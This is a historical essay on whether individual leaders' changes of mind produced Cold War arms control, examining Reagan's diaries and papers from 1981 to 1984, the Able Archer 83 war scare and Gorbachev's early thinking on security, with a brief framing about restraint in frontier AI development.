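# Leaders' changes of mind in arms control, and what they suggest about restraint in AI

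## What it means to say that a leader's change of mind produced arms control

Popular accounts of the Cold War often trace arms control to one leader's change of mind. The best-known example is Ronald Reagan, US president from 1981 to 1989. In October 1983 he watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the United States. Four years later he and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles. Readers of Euronews' *The nuclear war film that changed Reagan's mind* (2023) could easily conclude that the film led to the treaty. Axe repeated the story in November 2026 in *This T.V. Movie About Nuclear War Terrified Ronald Reagan*.

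Craig (2023), in *How a TV Show Changed the Cold War*, also credits the film and the other alarms of that autumn with a sharp reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy, but adds that Reagan was a nuclear abolitionist whose staff helped to hide the fact. If so, the film cannot have given Reagan that belief. It may have made an old belief more urgent, or had very little effect.

Whether a leader's change of mind produced arms control matters to anyone who hopes to repeat the result. If one film or one conversation can change a president's mind, then people who want restraint should look for the right person and the right argument. Some people now hope to do this for artificial intelligence, where a few governments and a handful of frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable models) make most of the important decisions. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download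 and run, weaken that hope because no single person can hold them back after release.

### Arms control and restraint

The textbook definition of arms control, from Larsen and Wirtz's *Arms Control and Cooperative Security* (2009), is any agreement among states to regulate part of their military strength, such as the number, type, location or readiness of their weapons. The strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin put more weight on motive. In a passage from their 1961 book, reprinted in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), they start from the observation that enemies also share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, cutting the costs and risks of the arms race, and limiting the violence if war comes anyway. *The Future of Arms Control* expresses the same idea in terms of game theory. War and preparation for war are not zero-sum, so an adversary's loss is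 not always one's own gain.

Arms control differs from disarmament, whose supporters see weapons as a main cause of war and want fewer of them. Arms controllers want to make war less likely, and Larsen and Wirtz point out that this could even mean agreeing to more weapons of a certain kind, if those weapons made both sides less tempted to strike first.

Even so, arms control goes against instinct. A state that arms for its own defence alarms its rival, which arms in turn, and both end up less safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. To escape it through an agreement, a government must let its safety depend partly on an enemy's good behaviour. This step looks so unnatural that people assume something must have happened to the person who took it, which is probably one reason stories of conversion are so attractive.

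Restraint is a wider term than arms control. It covers any decision not to build, test, deploy or use something that one could, with or without an agreement. A leader can take a unilateral step quickly. Bidgood (2025) recounts in *Five Questions on What History Can Teach Us About Today's Nuclear World* that in 1963 John F. Kennedy decided on his own to declare that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons above ground. A couple of months later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty. Sometimes no treaty follows and none is necessary. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush unilaterally withdrew short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev soon matched the move. Unilateral steps are better evidence of what a leader believed than treaties are, because a treaty is the joint product of two governments and may contain a good deal that neither leader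 wanted.

### Four histories that look alike from outside

Suppose a president who has spent years calling for more missiles signs a limit on them. At least four different sequences of events could have led to the signing.

The president may have undergone a **conversion**, meaning a lasting change in what a leader believes about a danger or about the value of restraint. A softer tone or a new negotiating tactic does not count. The famous stories are mostly about hawks, leaders known for favouring force or military strength, because doves, known for favouring negotiation, would not have to change their beliefs as much. The stories also tend to include a go-between, who may be a scientist, adviser, friend or rival, and who takes the argument to the person able to decide.

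Or the president may have acted on a **prior belief**, one that predated the film, the crisis or the conversation and only needed an opportunity. Bidgood's archival research suggests that Kennedy had strongly supported arms control long before the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the Soviet Union placed nuclear missiles in Cuba, and that the crisis gave him a better chance to act. Many specialists think instead that the crisis taught him the need for arms control. Other nuclear crises produced no arms control, and a president who thinks that a stronger deterrent prevents war could have responded to the Cuban crisis by ordering a build-up. In CISSM's *Why Leaders Pursue Arms Control*, the summary of a talk on this research, Bidgood also asks whether a belief in mutual restraint is enough to produce a treaty without a crisis.

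**Calculated restraint** requires no change of conviction. A leader gives up a weapon or slows a technology because doing so serves political or military interests. Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, described measures against surprise attack as compatible with national military policy rather than a renunciation of it, so a general who has never doubted the value of nuclear weapons could support them.

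Finally, there may have been a **replacement**. People may say that "Washington" or "Moscow" changed its mind when a different person took office and no individual changed their mind. The other party to the negotiation can also have a new leader, who accepts an offer that the last one refused.

### Four questions to put to each case

To say that a leader's change of mind produced arms control is to make several claims at once. Each needs its own evidence.

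1. **Did the belief change?** The best evidence is private and dates from both before and after the supposed turning point: diaries, letters, minutes, recordings. One clear statement of the "new" belief from years earlier is enough to turn a conversion into a prior belief. For the change to count as lasting, it also has to show up later, when holding to it was awkward.
2. **Did that change cause the decision?** Here the order of events matters, as do the reasons the leader gave in private when choosing. A leader who overruled advisers makes a stronger case than one who approved a plan already on the desk.
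3. **Did the other side respond?** Only the other government's records can settle why it did. It may have been answering the leader's new attitude, or it may have had troubles of its own.
4. **Did the result last?** The evidence is what governments did in later years: whether they complied, and whether their successors kept the agreement or left it.

The chain can break at any point. A leader may sincerely come to fear a weapon but change nothing, because the armed services object or the legislature will not pay. It is especially easy to assume that a belief caused a decision. *Learning and foreign policy* (Levy 1994) lists five leaders, from Harry Truman in Korea to George H. W. Bush in the Persian Gulf, who invoked the "lessons of Munich", the failed attempt to appease Hitler in 1938. The lesson may have guided all five, but a leader who had already decided to stand firm would also find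 Munich convenient to mention, so we cannot tell from the speeches alone whether the lesson influenced the decision.

### Would someone else have done the same?

The second question rests on an older one. In *Do Leaders Matter and How Would We Know?*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (2013) asked whether another person in the same office would have acted differently. If not, the leader's beliefs did not cause the outcome.

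Several rival explanations suggest that another leader might have done the same. Structural realists, such as Kenneth Waltz, explain what states do mainly by their relative power. On their account, a state accepts limits when its position makes them worthwhile, whoever is in charge. A second explanation is cost, since a government that cannot afford the next round of weapons has reason enough to negotiate. A third is public pressure. Anti-nuclear protest was widespread in 1983, and elected leaders want to be re-elected. A fourth is bureaucratic bargaining, in which ministries and armed services negotiate over their own interests and the leader signs what they have settled.

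Don Casler and Keren Yarhi-Milo, whom Jervis mentored, set out his replies in a roundtable that opens with Gavin's *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*. People facing the same danger can respond differently. Winston Churchill warned about Germany soon after Hitler took power, while Neville Chamberlain reached similar conclusions only in March 1939. Domestic politics explains continuity in policy better than change, which often comes when a leader dies or loses office. Officials' bureaucratic posts did not predict their positions on Berlin, the Korean War or Cuba.

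These are good replies, but they establish only that individuals differ. Chamberlain did eventually change his mind. Jervis himself later argued the other side. Casler and Yarhi-Milo report that, after reviewing the American presidents since the Cold War, he concluded that one cannot clearly infer that their individual differences played a large role in the course of US foreign policy. Byman and Pollack (2001) are more confident, and argue in *Let Us Now Praise Great Men* for bringing the statesman back into the explanation.

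Nobody can rerun history with a different leader, so the usual substitute is to imagine the most plausible rival in office. Informed people reach different conclusions when they do this. *How much does Trump matter?*, published in The Strategist, suggests that Al Gore, had he become president in 2001, would probably have gone to war in Afghanistan but not in Iraq. Frank Harvey, whose book is reviewed in *Ideology, Realpolitik, and US Foreign Policy*, argues that Gore would in all probability have invaded Iraq as well.

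The political scientist Stephen Dyson, following Fred Greenstein, argues that a leader's personality matters most when several options are reasonable. It matters less in routine business, where leaders are interchangeable, and in extreme emergencies, when (in Jervis's phrase) the "room is on fire" and any leader would react the same way. On that reasoning, the months after a nuclear crisis may reveal more about a leader than its worst hours do, because the leader can then negotiate, rearm or do nothing.

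To test whether Reagan's change of mind mattered, one has to imagine him still in office but without the change. Imagining another president in his place tests only whether Reagan himself mattered, and a leader could matter because of strong beliefs he already held rather than because he changed his mind.

### Why memoirs overstate turning points

Much of the evidence that leaders changed their minds comes from people's later recollections. In a passage reproduced in *Evaluating Memoirs*, Conor Cruise O'Brien explains that historians rank memoirs low as evidence because memory fails, authors want to win old arguments or clear their names, and anyone who publishes an account of their own part in events has a fair share of vanity. Historians prefer scraps written at the time and never meant for the public, and they mainly trust memoirs when the author admits something damaging to himself or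 herself.

Hindsight especially distorts accounts of turning points. Someone who knows how the story ended can pick out the evening when everything changed, though it seemed ordinary at the time. The go-between also has a motive to tell the story this way, because it gives them the role of persuader.

Robert Kennedy's *Thirteen Days*, a memoir of the missile crisis published in 1969, is a cautionary case. It gave rise to the belief that he had grown during the crisis from a reflexive hawk into a careful diplomat. The historian Sheldon Stern compared that story with the secret recordings of the meetings. Stern's *Robert Caro and the Mythical Cuban Missile Crisis* describes Robert Kennedy as the leading opponent of trading American missiles in Turkey for the Soviet ones in Cuba. He was still pressing a hard line on 20 November, weeks after the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had agreed to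 withdraw the missiles. That day he urged his brother, the president, to give no public assurance that the United States would not invade Cuba. Stern's *Robert Caro Gets Bobby Kennedy Wrong* calls the story of the transformation false and essentially Robert Kennedy's own invention.

The book describes a change of character that the tapes contradict, and it also leaves out the missile trade, which did take place. According to AwesomeStories, which draws on the historian Philip Nash, Ted Sorensen edited the manuscript and admitted in 1989 that he had deleted every reference to the trade because it was still secret.

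Archives can also be unreliable. The historian Bernadotte Schmitt found that the collections of diplomatic papers published in 1914 omitted or altered scores of documents, and that officials had fabricated others. Schmitt said that one of his early studies, which relied on these collections, became of little use.

### Selection on success

Even perfect records would mislead historians who studied only the cases that ended in agreement. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, illustrates this with an example from economics. Scholars who wanted to know why some poor countries grew fast studied the ones that had: Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five had kept workers under tight control, so many scholars concluded that repressing labour helped growth.

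Geddes scored developing countries on labour repression from 1 (free unions) to 4 (illegal or wholly controlled unions) and compared the scores with growth between 1960 and 1982. Among East Asian countries, repression accounted statistically for 56% of the variation in growth. In a much wider sample that included slow growers, the figure fell to 7%, and more repression went with slightly slower growth. Governments in stagnant countries had repressed labour just as often. Geddes claimed only that the five success stories could never have supported the theory, not that this simple test disproved it.

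The same error threatens the study of leaders. Any leader's record falls into one of four boxes:

| | Restraint followed | No restraint followed |
|---|---|---|
| **Belief changed** | The famous stories | Conversions that came to nothing |
| **Belief did not change** | Prior belief with a window, or calculated restraint | Most leaders, most of the time |

Writers on arms control spend most of their time on leaders who changed their minds and then achieved arms control. Cases where a leader changed his or her mind and no arms control followed are the hardest to find, because few people write books about them. If there are many such cases, conviction is a weak cause of arms control, however moving the successes are.

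The critics face a difficulty too. *Insights and Pitfalls* warns that debates about selection bias often get stuck on what the proper comparison is. For arms control, the comparison group could be all heads of government, those with nuclear weapons, or those who had just lived through a crisis. How much a leader's conviction appears to matter may depend on which group a researcher picks.

### What each kind of evidence can show

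Archives provide the most direct evidence of what a leader believed. Bidgood used them to see what presidents thought before their election, how little those views changed in office, and how they shaped policy. But governments release such records decades late, and some never do.

Comparing leaders in similar situations brings failures back into consideration. A single case can weaken a claim, because if one leader took the same step without a change of mind, a change of mind was not necessary for it. But no two situations match exactly, so a determined reader can usually find some other difference to explain the result.

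Statistical studies cover many leaders, but in less detail. Kellogg Insight's *Do Leaders Matter?* describes a study in which the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken gathered data on 1,108 national leaders from 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Of these leaders, 65 died in office of natural causes and 12 in accidents. Such deaths rarely have anything to do with the state of the economy, so a change in growth straight afterwards is a fair sign that the leader mattered. But because the method compares one leader with the next, it measures the effect of replacing a leader and cannot detect when a leader changes their mind while in office.

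In experiments, researchers can change one thing at a time, such as the message a person hears, and measure the response. But their subjects are seldom heads of government, and the settings are simplified. According to The Strategist, attempts to measure the effect of leadership in companies or laboratories have sometimes produced figures of 10% or 15%, and there is no good reason to apply those numbers to a superpower summit.

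Current reporting is the weakest of the five kinds of evidence, and almost all the evidence about AI comes from it. It can establish what a leader said, when, and to whom. Bidgood is cautious even about Donald Trump, who has often spoken of his fear of nuclear weapons, because without the declassified record it is hard to tell how far his words reflect his beliefs. The head of an AI company speaks to investors, regulators, employees and rivals, often all at once, and has reasons to sound worried or reassuring that have little to do with belief. Until private records appear, the most useful sign is whether the speaker then makes a sacrifice that the old belief would have ruled out.

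## Reagan's diaries and papers, 1981 to 1984

Reagan kept a diary throughout his presidency, and the US government has released many related papers, so historians can compare what he believed before and after the autumn of 1983. They have to compare his views on two separate questions, which accounts of his change of mind often conflate: whether the world should get rid of nuclear weapons, and whether the Soviet leaders honestly feared an American attack.

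### Before the autumn of 1983

On 18 November 1981, ten months into his presidency, Reagan made the offer he later called the zero option. The United States planned to station new Pershing II and ground-launched cruise missiles in Western Europe. According to a White House file in the Reagan Library, he would cancel both deployments if the Soviet Union dismantled its SS-20, SS-4 and SS-5 missiles.

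The offer is ambiguous evidence of what Reagan believed. He was asking Moscow to scrap weapons it already had in exchange for the United States giving up weapons it had not yet deployed, and an official who wanted no agreement at all could have supported the offer because he expected Moscow to refuse.

His words over the next two years are harder to explain away. In a radio address on 17 April 1982 (Reagan Library, 1982), he said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and told those protesting against it that he was with them. The Stimson Center's *The Canonical Affirmation* (2019) dates his first use of that line to a speech to the Japanese parliament on 11 November 1983, but he had said much the same thing nearly nineteen months earlier. The later date would make the line look like a product of that frightening autumn, because the speech came a month after he saw *The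 Day After* and on the last day of a NATO nuclear exercise.

Reagan gave his most hostile speech about the Soviet Union, in which he called it an "evil empire", to a convention of evangelical Christians on 8 March 1983. The historian Simon Miles notes in *The War Scare That Wasn't* that Reagan also called in that speech for cuts in nuclear arsenals and, one day, for their "total elimination".

Two weeks later Reagan proposed a defence against missiles. In his *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative* (1983), he accepted that the threat of retaliation had prevented nuclear war for more than three decades, but he wanted something better to rely on. In another part of the speech, reproduced in the Los Angeles Times' *Address on Defense and National Security*, he warned that Soviet weapons could now destroy virtually all American missiles on the ground, though he did not think the Soviet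 Union was planning a war.

Reagan saw missile defence as a way out of the nuclear age, but Miles shows from East European archives that Warsaw Pact officials believed it was the last part of a plan to attack them. In the plan they feared, accurate new American missiles would destroy most Soviet weapons in a first strike, and the shield would stop the few left. This is an unusually pure case of the security dilemma, since the measure that frightened Moscow came partly from Reagan's dislike of nuclear weapons.

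Reagan had also begun to talk about negotiation. On 17 January 1983 he signed a directive that, according to State Department historians, set a four-part agenda for dealing with Moscow: arms control, human rights, regional conflicts and bilateral relations. On 16 July, in his *Radio Address to the Nation on Arms Control and Reduction* (1983), he praised the speech on peace that Kennedy had given at American University twenty years earlier.

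All of these statements came before the film. Speechwriters drafted most of them, and a president facing large anti-nuclear protests had good political reasons to make them. But Reagan kept returning to the subject before very different audiences, and Craig's claim that his staff tried to hide his abolitionism suggests that it was not their idea.

### October and November 1983

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. On 10 October, at Camp David, Reagan watched a tape of *The Day After*, which ABC was to broadcast on 20 November. He wrote in his *Diary Entry* (1983) for 10 October that the film was powerfully done and had left him "greatly depressed". Popular accounts usually stop quoting there, but he went on to write that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there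 was never a nuclear war, which was already his policy.

Twelve days later, in another *Radio Address to the Nation on Arms Control and Reduction* (1983), he said that no issue concerned him more than reducing nuclear arms. This is weak evidence of the film's effect, because the July address was on the same subject. He also complained in the later address that American good faith was meeting with frustration, which doesn't suggest he had decided that his own side must change.

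From 2 to 11 November NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff, without troops, practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. In Miles's account of the scenario, Soviet forces invaded Western Europe and used chemical weapons, and NATO replied in kind, then with nuclear strikes on East European cities, and finally with an all-out attack. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the exercise, NATO used new procedures and message formats that year for the move from conventional to nuclear war, and staff also pretended to raise their forces through each stage of alert, whereas earlier exercises had begun at full alert.

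Reagan was travelling in Asia from 8 to 14 November, so he was away for the last four days of the exercise. On 16 November he met his secretary of state, George Shultz, to discuss what he called in his diary a "pipe line outside the bureaucracy" to the Soviets. According to minutes in the Reagan Library, he also ordered a small group of officials that day to review relations with Moscow in complete confidentiality.

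Reagan's *Diary Entry* (1983) for 18 November, two days later, contains the lines that historians quote most. He wrote that the Soviets were "so defense minded, so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States ought to tell them, without going soft on them, that no one in America intended to attack them. He added that he could not see what they had that anyone would want.

In the same entry, Reagan called *The Day After* "anti-nuke" propaganda and wrote that Shultz would go on ABC right after the broadcast to argue that the film showed why the country must keep doing what it was doing. He also recorded "a most sobering experience" in the White House situation room, where the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed him on the plan for responding to a nuclear attack. Reagan had asked for this plan in October 1981, so the briefing resulted from an interest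 he had taken two years earlier.

About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After* on 20 November. Reagan did not mention it in his diary that day. He wrote that Nancy was away, that he was lonesome, and that he had spent part of the afternoon watching Errol Flynn in *Robin Hood*.

### The speech of 16 January 1984

The small group met over breakfast at the State Department on 19 November. According to the department's *Editorial Note* on the speech that followed, the group discussed the need for an address to clarify American policy. Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on the National Security Council staff, began a draft that month and finished it in mid-December. The White House then postponed delivery to January.

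Reagan's *Address to the Nation and Other Countries on United States-Soviet Relations* (1984) sounded very different from the "evil empire" speech. He said that the two countries shared an interest in avoiding war and reducing arms, and that his policy went beyond deterrence. He imagined a Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, sheltering from the rain with an American couple, Jim and Sally, and finding they would rather talk about children and work than about their governments. He promised that the United States did not threaten the Soviet Union.

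The speech's tone was newer than its proposals. Reagan offered the zero option for medium-range missiles, reminding listeners that he had first proposed it more than two years earlier. He said that he supported "a zero option for all nuclear arms", and prefaced his dream of a world without nuclear weapons with "As I've said before". He quoted Kennedy's 1963 speech, as he had in July. He also argued that the American military build-up had made the world safer, and that people who spoke of a growing danger of war were "profoundly mistaken".

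Reagan wrote in his diary that evening that "all of us" had crafted the speech to counter Soviet propaganda that the Americans were not sincere about peace or arms reductions. He added that it held the door open if the Soviets meant what they said. West Germany's foreign minister danced for joy when he read the text, according to his aides. The Soviet news agency TASS dismissed the speech as propaganda that restated the known American position. Its specific proposals did largely restate that position.

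### The case for a reversal

The best-known argument for a turning point is in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), by the political scientist Beth Fischer. She argued that US policy towards the Soviet Union changed direction between October 1983 and January 1984, and that Reagan himself led the change. On her account, the film, the war plan briefing and Able Archer made him realise how easily a nuclear war could begin by mistake. The timing of the January speech supports her argument, because Reagan gave it more than a year before Gorbachev took power in March 1985 and so cannot merely have been responding to a friendlier Soviet leader.

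Later accounts are more dramatic. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *ABLE ARCHER at 35* describes the war scare as an apparent "epiphany" for Reagan. Fred Kaplan's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021) suggests that the Cold War might not have ended as it did if Reagan had not realised after Able Archer that his words and actions had gone too far.

The dates support part of this. No draft of the January speech existed before the November breakfast, and its tone was new. The private channel and the secret review also date from that November.

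The evidence for the supposed causes is weaker. Reagan ordered the review on 16 November, two days before the war plan briefing, so the briefing cannot explain it. He saw *The Day After* early enough for it to have influenced him, but he wrote a defence of deterrence that same day, and five weeks later he was planning how to use the broadcast to his advantage. He could still have been shaken by the film while disliking its politics. His diary gives good evidence that the film depressed him, but no evidence that it changed his policy.

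The "reversal" also looks smaller if we compare the January speech with everything before it, not just the "evil empire" speech. Arms control had been on the official agenda for a year, and Reagan had been publicly calling for abolition for at least ten months. An election ten months away gave him another reason to sound peaceful, and some American journalists explained the speech that way at the time.

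The documents better fit a second reading, in which Reagan had long wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and what changed was his view of Soviet fear. In an address of 22 November 1982, also in the Reagan Library, he promised that the United States would never use its forces except in response to attack. He also reassured Americans that Soviet leaders, facing a strong deterrent, were very unlikely to attack, but he did not discuss whether those leaders believed his promise. A year later, he wrote in his diary that somebody ought to tell them the United States would not attack first. He was proposing to repeat his earlier assurance, presumably because he had realized that Moscow did not believe it.

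Seven months after Able Archer, Reagan still thought the Soviets might be afraid of the United States. In a diary entry of 14 June 1984, which the National Security Archive (2013) reproduces, he wrote that he still had good reason to think they were plotting against the United States, but that "maybe they are scared of us". He wanted to meet the new Soviet leader, Konstantin Chernenko, and explore this face to face. His "maybe" sounds less like a sudden change of mind than a new possibility he was considering alongside his old suspicion.

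### What Reagan knew about the Soviet alert

Soviet forces did react to Able Archer, but Reagan may not have known about the reaction when he wrote the November entry. State Department historians searched his daily intelligence briefings and other sources for evidence that anyone had told him or other senior policymakers about the heightened Soviet alert. They found only an item in one intelligence bulletin of 10 November. US intelligence did not learn the full extent of the Soviet air force alert until two weeks after the exercise ended. The historians conclude that what prompted the diary entry "remains unclear".

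A simpler candidate for the source of Reagan's idea is a memo on possible channels to Moscow, which his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, sent him on 16 November. McFarlane wrote that many analysts and observers recently back from the Soviet Union had described a high level of anxiety there. Two days later Reagan was writing about Soviet paranoia. The memo may not have given him the idea, but its timing and subject fit, and this explanation doesn't require him to have known about a secret alert.

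The more famous go-between is Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for British intelligence. He reported that KGB headquarters feared a surprise nuclear attack, and the British passed some of his reports to Washington. In Kaplan's account, McFarlane showed them to Reagan days after the exercise, and Reagan read them with "genuine anxiety".

That version depends on what McFarlane remembered many years later. In a 2009 interview, which the National Security Archive cites, he recalled that the Soviet reaction to Able Archer was on Reagan's mind during the Asian trip and that they had discussed it on Air Force One. He had remembered it differently in December 1988, in a conversation recorded in the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the later investigation of Able Archer. He agreed then that he had discussed such reports with Reagan several times in 1983 and 1984,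 but said Reagan had thought the Soviets were either paranoid in ways that Americans could not let bother them, or pretending to be afraid in order to intimidate the West. He also said that neither Gordievsky nor the war scare had changed the president's policy, and that Reagan had always meant to build up American strength in his first term and turn to diplomacy in his second.

The 1988 version deserves more weight because it is closer to the events, but it does not quite fit the diary either. Reagan would not have written that "we ought to tell them" otherwise if he had thought Soviet fear was something to ignore. January 1984 was also a year before his second term began, so if there was a plan, Reagan was ahead of it. McFarlane had served the policy he was describing, and it was more flattering to say that the change had been planned all along than to admit that it was a surprise.

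The dates do not support the National Security Archive's account of the June 1984 entry. Its introduction says Reagan weighed a "rather stunning array of indicators" from US intelligence before he concluded that the Soviets might be scared, but that phrase comes from a memo that CIA director William Casey sent on 19 June, five days after Reagan wrote the entry. Reagan himself mentioned a letter from Chernenko that he thought supported his idea. In May, an official intelligence estimate had stated that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict. Reagan was wondering about a more general fear, so he did not strictly contradict his analysts, but the idea did not come from them.

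### How dangerous was Able Archer?

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent body, made the strongest official case that the danger was real in a February 1990 report, declassified in 2015. After reading hundreds of documents and conducting more than 75 interviews, the board found that the Warsaw Pact's military reaction had been "unparalleled in scale". Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions. Air units in Eastern Europe went on alert, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. Nearly all other flying stopped from 4 to 10 November, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat.

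The board wrote that Soviet military leaders "may have been seriously concerned" that the exercise was cover for a real attack, and that the depth of this concern was hard to gauge. It was more critical of the American analysts who dismissed the war scare as propaganda in 1984, because they had explained away facts that did not fit that view.

More evidence appeared in February 2021, when the State Department published a memo by Leonard Perroots, who was intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe during Able Archer. Early in the exercise, he learned that Soviet fighter-bombers in East Germany were armed and ready to leave within thirty minutes. If the order applied to every regiment, at least 108 aircraft were on alert. His commander asked whether to raise the readiness of American forces, and Perroots advised him to wait. The National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare "Potentially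 Disastrous"* (2021) also highlights his statement, based on an intelligence report of December 1983, that the alert of the Soviet 4th Air Army had "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". The note containing his memo is no longer on the official website, where the State Department's *Appendix* now begins at item B.

Kaplan concluded from these documents that top Soviet leaders had thought the exercise was real. But the State Department's historians wrote that the available evidence leaves it unclear whether anyone in the military leadership or the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, believed that an attack was coming.

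Miles, writing in 2020, argues that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack. He says most accounts of a near-war, including Fischer's, relied on Western sources, above all Gordievsky. Miles used the archives of the Soviet Union's allies. East German officers knew the outline of the Able Archer exercise beforehand and noted that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. Czechoslovak military intelligence gave it little more than a page. RYaN, the intelligence programme that had supposedly convinced Moscow that an attack was near, was still a research project, and its staff did not settle its list of 292 warning signs until 1986. The Politburo met on 15 November and discussed domestic business. Gorbachev, then a member, later said that Able Archer had never come before it.

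Miles's weakest argument concerns when the Soviet alert ended. He says it ended on 9 November, just as the exercise moved to the use of nuclear weapons, and that frightened commanders would not have relaxed then. But the intelligence board dated the return to normal to 11 November, when the exercise finished, as one would expect if commanders were worried. Miles acknowledges that his wider case also has a gap, because most of the relevant Russian files are still closed.

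The two sides are partly describing different people. It is quite possible that the Politburo paid no attention while air force commanders in Germany and Poland loaded nuclear weapons, and Miles accepts that some military districts took precautions. The evidence suggests that the Kremlin was not about to strike first, but it does not rule out an accident or misjudgement further down the chain of command, especially if Perroots had given different advice.

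The dispute matters less than it seems to for understanding Reagan's beliefs, because a leader acts on the danger he perceives, and its true size may emerge decades later or never. Reagan could have been moved by the thought of Soviet fear even if Miles is right, and proof that the board is right would not show that he knew what the Soviet air force was doing. He may also have been right that Soviet leaders were afraid in general but wrong about that particular week. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, had warned an American visitor in June 1983 that war might come through miscalculation, and Miles himself describes the men in Moscow as uncertain and on edge.

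### The first two questions

Reagan wanted to be rid of nuclear weapons before he saw *The Day After*, so the film did not convert him to that view. His view of the Soviet leaders did change, though modestly. In November 1983 he began to take seriously the idea that they were afraid of the United States, and he still did in June 1984, when his own intelligence agencies were telling him that the war scare was mostly propaganda. The papers don't show what caused this change, and the film is among the less likely candidates.

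Without this change of mind, Reagan would still have had the zero option as a standing proposal in 1984, a four-part agenda that included arms control, a military build-up that he thought had strengthened his negotiating position, and an election to win. He would probably have given some kind of conciliatory speech. It is harder to imagine him stressing so heavily that the United States threatened nobody, or pressing to meet Chernenko on a "gut feeling", because in his diary he tied both impulses directly to Soviet fear. His new belief therefore helped cause his search for contact, though the terms he offered still came from his old one. He had not reached an arms control agreement by the end of 1984.

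## Gorbachev's decisions and the treaty of 1987

Three Soviet leaders died during Reagan's first years in office: Leonid Brezhnev in November 1982, Andropov in February 1984 and Chernenko in March 1985. The Communist Party then chose Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54. In December 1987 he signed a treaty close to the zero option that Moscow had refused six years earlier. Gorbachev changed his own position several times once he was in power, so the treaty may be partly the result of what he learned in office, and not only of the change in leader.

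### How Gorbachev's view of security formed

Gorbachev had very little experience of arms control in 1985. In *Political learning by doing*, the political scientist Janice Stein (1994) calls him a relatively uncommitted thinker on security who was open to experts. She argues that he was strongly motivated to learn because he wanted to reform his country, and that he learned by trial and error from policies that failed.

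The idea that nobody could win a nuclear war was already familiar in Moscow. *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, by Savranskaya and Blanton, describes General Staff studies from 1968 and 1972. Soviet doctrine assumed that armies would advance across Europe at 150 kilometres a day. The planners found that armies could not advance even 50 kilometres a day on a nuclear battlefield, and that most of the soldiers would die of radiation poisoning. By the early 1980s Soviet leaders were saying in public that victory was impossible. Yet they kept building missiles to match or overtake the American arsenal, as the historian Vladislav Zubok points out in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*.

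Gorbachev promoted people who wanted to act on the idea. They included Alexander Yakovlev, a close adviser; Eduard Shevardnadze, who became foreign minister; and Anatoly Chernyaev, an aide who kept a diary. Because Gorbachev chose them himself, their influence is hard to separate from his own inclinations.

He also listened to physicists. Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, had advised the government on arms control since Brezhnev's time and knew many Western scientists. In November 1983, the month of Able Archer, a small American delegation went to Moscow to discuss missile defence with his group. One member, Jeremy Stone (1983), who ran the Federation of American Scientists, traced the visit to an open letter that Soviet scientists had sent to the West. In *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions*, another member, the physicist Frank von Hippel (2017),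 recalls learning after March 1985 that Velikhov's group had been advising Gorbachev.

Velikhov's main argument was that the Soviet Union need not fear Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the planned missile shield, because countermeasures would cost far less than the shield. Gorbachev adopted this argument, and von Hippel quotes him as saying that a tenth of the American investment would be enough to frustrate SDI.

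In *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow Oct. 14, 1997*, Velikhov spoke candidly to Metta Spencer about how far his influence went. In July 1986 he brought American scientists to Kazakhstan with seismographs, to show that instruments near the Soviet test site could verify a ban on nuclear tests. The defence ministry thought 300 kilometres from the site was too close, and the Politburo wanted more discussion. Velikhov asked Gorbachev afterwards what to do, got a vague answer, and carried on. He had less success with SDI. Officials in the party and the ministries believed the Americans were far enough ahead to build it whatever the obstacles, and they pressed this view on Gorbachev. Velikhov's admission that he "was not strong enough to counteract it" makes him a more credible witness than most go-betweens.

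Gorbachev and Reagan first met in Geneva in November 1985. According to *A Model for Effective Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Kimball, 2025), they agreed that a nuclear war cannot be won, as Reagan had been saying since 1982, and that neither side would seek superiority. They also agreed to aim for halving their arsenals and for an interim agreement on medium-range missiles. Savranskaya and Blanton put more weight on Gorbachev's discovery there that Reagan really wanted to abolish nuclear weapons.

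In January 1986, Gorbachev proposed abolishing nuclear weapons by the year 2000. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, had ordered a few officers to draft the plan in secret the previous spring. According to Savranskaya and Blanton, the drafters thought the Americans would almost certainly refuse, much as the American officials behind the zero option had expected Moscow to refuse. If the Americans did accept, the Soviet Union would keep its advantage in conventional forces. Gorbachev was more serious about the proposal. His spokesman, Andrei Grachev, later suggested that Gorbachev trapped the generals into supporting deep cuts by adopting their own plan.

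Chernyaev wrote in his diary on 18 January that Gorbachev seemed to have decided to end the arms race at all costs, because "no one will attack us even if we disarm totally". He added that the country could not revive under the burden of the arms race. Years later Chernyaev dismissed the proposal as mainly military propaganda, but he did not see it that way at the time. The diary also suggests that Gorbachev had two motives, safety and the economy, and that his aide thought both applied.

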